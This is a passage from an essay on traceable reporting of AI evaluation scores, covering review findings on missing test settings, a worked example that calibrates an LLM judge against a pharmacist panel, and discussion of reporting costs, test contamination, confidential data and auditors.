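| Basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as temperature and maximum response length | At least one missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| The same settings, where both the developer and an outsider reported a result | Developers gave 0.0% of them on average, outsiders 16.6% |
| Documentation of each benchmark | Median of 10.7% complete |
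| Independent confirmation | One organisation only for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
| Agreement where several organisations reported the same metric | Differences above a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases |

The 10.7% figure, about three of the 28 fields on a card, probably overstates the problem. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the main source of benchmark descriptions, so the typical benchmark may have scored low because the database lacked its description, even if its designers had documented it well. Likewise, the database may be missing a temperature that a developer mentioned in a PDF. Some of the 94 disagreements could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. The lack of independent results is harder to dismiss, since people collect outside results more often than any other kind in public leaderboards.

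Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they described the context of a test, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (comprehensively). The average score was 0.86. Information about the evaluators' access and resources averaged 0.35, and information about how they were chosen and paid averaged 0.15. None of the reports said when its findings would become obsolete.

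None of these reviews focuses on reward models or on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a policy model with a reward model. They are therefore indirect evidence about how alignment scores are reported, and reporting of scores from private reward models could be better or worse than the reviews found.

### One invented score, stated twice

Suppose a company announces a new chatbot with this sentence:

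> Assistant 5 scores 91% on medical safety.

The company asked the chatbot 2,000 questions about medicines and had a judge pass or fail each answer. The judge passed 1,820, or 91%. This figure isn't traceable because readers don't know what counted as safe, who decided that, or whether the judge was reliable.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | 85% ± 5 percentage points (k = 2) |
| Measurand | Share of Assistant 5's answers to single questions in English about medicines that the reference panel would pass, using the instructions from the public version of the chatbot |
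| Reference | "Accurate medicine advice", version 2, as applied by a majority of five pharmacists who could look up facts |
| Scoring model | Judge J, version of 1 September 2026, run by its provider (level L1), with hashes of its instructions and template. The company did not use Judge J to train Assistant 5. |
| Calibration data | 400 further answers, chosen at random and graded by both judge and panel. Both passed 332 and both failed 28. Only the judge passed 32, and only the panel passed 8. |
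| Uncertainty budget, in percentage points | Choice of the 2,000 questions 0.6; correction of the judge 1.6; choice of pharmacists 1.4; drift of the judge 0.6; combined 2.3 |
| Date and validity | Calibrated 2–6 November 2026. Valid until 31 January 2027 for this version of Assistant 5, or until the judge changes, the judge fails a weekly check or medical guidance changes. |
| Not covered | Longer conversations, other languages, and whether patients follow the advice |

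On the 400 answers, the judge passed 364 (91%) and the panel 340 (85%), so the company subtracts 6 points from the judge's result. The original 91% lies outside the final interval of 80% to 90%. If the company also wants to claim an improvement over Assistant 4, the panel has to grade some of Assistant 4's answers, because the judge may overrate the two models by different amounts.

Under an existing standard, STREAM, the company in the example could report 91% ± 1.3 points for one run, name the judge and give its agreement with the pharmacists as a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Readers would learn that the judge was imperfect, but not that it was too lenient or that the corrected score was 85%. They could work out both from the four counts in the calibration row.

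A traceable announcement can be short. The company could write, "In November 2026, pharmacists would have passed 85% ± 5% of Assistant 5's answers to questions about medicines," and link to the table.

### The cost of fuller reporting

The most practical objection is that all this takes time. If five pharmacists each grade 400 answers, they give 2,000 verdicts, which takes 100 hours at three minutes per verdict. The company needs extra verdicts to estimate how much the choice of pharmacists matters. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that longer reports could burden small organisations, whose evaluators are often already short of time.

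Much of the reporting takes less work than the grading. Zhu and Zhang say that software can collect eight of their 24 items automatically and that nine more require only careful writing. The other seven need a pilot study, which would have taken about 2% of the calls in their project. Ghosh and colleagues avoid forms where they can, because earlier schemes that relied on people to fill in documents by hand never became widespread.

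Requirements can also depend on the stakes. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need only a log of the judge's version and settings. A published comparison should add a calibration and an uncertainty budget. If a hospital or regulator will rely on the score, an outsider should also check the calibration. STREAM already does this in one of its criteria, which requires less for tests that contribute little to a safety assessment. AISI describes similar advice from the French institute that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform.

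Reporting requirements should depend on how somebody uses a score, whatever the original purpose of the test. Otherwise, a developer could call a test informal to avoid stricter requirements and then quote the result in an advertisement.

### Training to the test

Developers may train on published test questions, judge's instructions and panel labels, just as they may train on a published reference set. OpenEval argues that openness also helps to prevent this, because developers can filter known questions out of their training data and outsiders can look for signs of cheating. It also accepts safeguards, such as holding some questions back, giving data only to verified users, or publishing it after a fixed delay.

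These safeguards work better for ordinary benchmarks than for reward models and judges, because a developer with access to the scoring model can train against it without the test questions. The example statement therefore says whether the company used the judge in training. An evaluator could also keep the judge's instructions private until a new version is in use, but outsiders could then examine them only after people had acted on the scores.

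### Confidential preference data

Preference pairs can contain private conversations, and companies spend a lot of money collecting them. A company may reasonably refuse to publish them.

An evaluator can calibrate a reward model without its training data by comparing the model's scores with a panel's ratings of new responses. Similarly, a factory can test a hardness machine on certified blocks without knowing how the manufacturer built it. The company that trained the reward model could publish the new responses and their ratings while keeping its preference pairs secret. Outsiders couldn't check the training labels for errors, but they could still see how those errors affected scores on the new responses.

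When the calibration data are also sensitive, the company can show them only to an auditor. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for details that might help somebody build a weapon. The developer would leave them out of its public report, give them to an independent organisation such as a government institute, and include a statement from that organisation in the report. According to AISI, the Canadian institute takes a similar position, combining as much openness as possible with "selective disclosure" of dangerous material.

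An auditor's usefulness is limited by their independence and access. Staufer and colleagues heard in interviews that companies currently decide whether to let outside auditors examine their models. A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor. Auditors should state who chose and paid them, what data they saw and which calculations they repeated. They should describe specific checks, such as "we recalculated the correction from all 400 pairs of verdicts", because "an independent expert reviewed our methods" would tell readers almost nothing.

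### Careless answers

People can fill in any checklist without thinking. STREAM tries to discourage this with specific questions, such as whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues had five people use a nearly final version to grade two model reports, and then clarified the wording. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for a thorough description of a bad test. It can even get full marks for validation without checking its judge, if it briefly explains why not.

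That rule is still useful, because readers learn when nobody has checked the judge. Zhu and Zhang similarly accept "unmeasured" as an answer. Ghosh and colleagues display the missing fields rather than passing or failing reports. Strict pass marks could encourage companies to invent an answer when admitting the gap would be more informative.

Numbers that others can recalculate are harder to fill in carelessly than a box marked "validated". Anyone can check that the four counts in the example statement produce a 6-point correction. This wouldn't show whether the pharmacists had read the answers properly, so an auditor could have other pharmacists regrade 100 of the 400. That would probably expose a panel that had passed 15 percentage points too many answers, but could easily miss an excess of 3 points.
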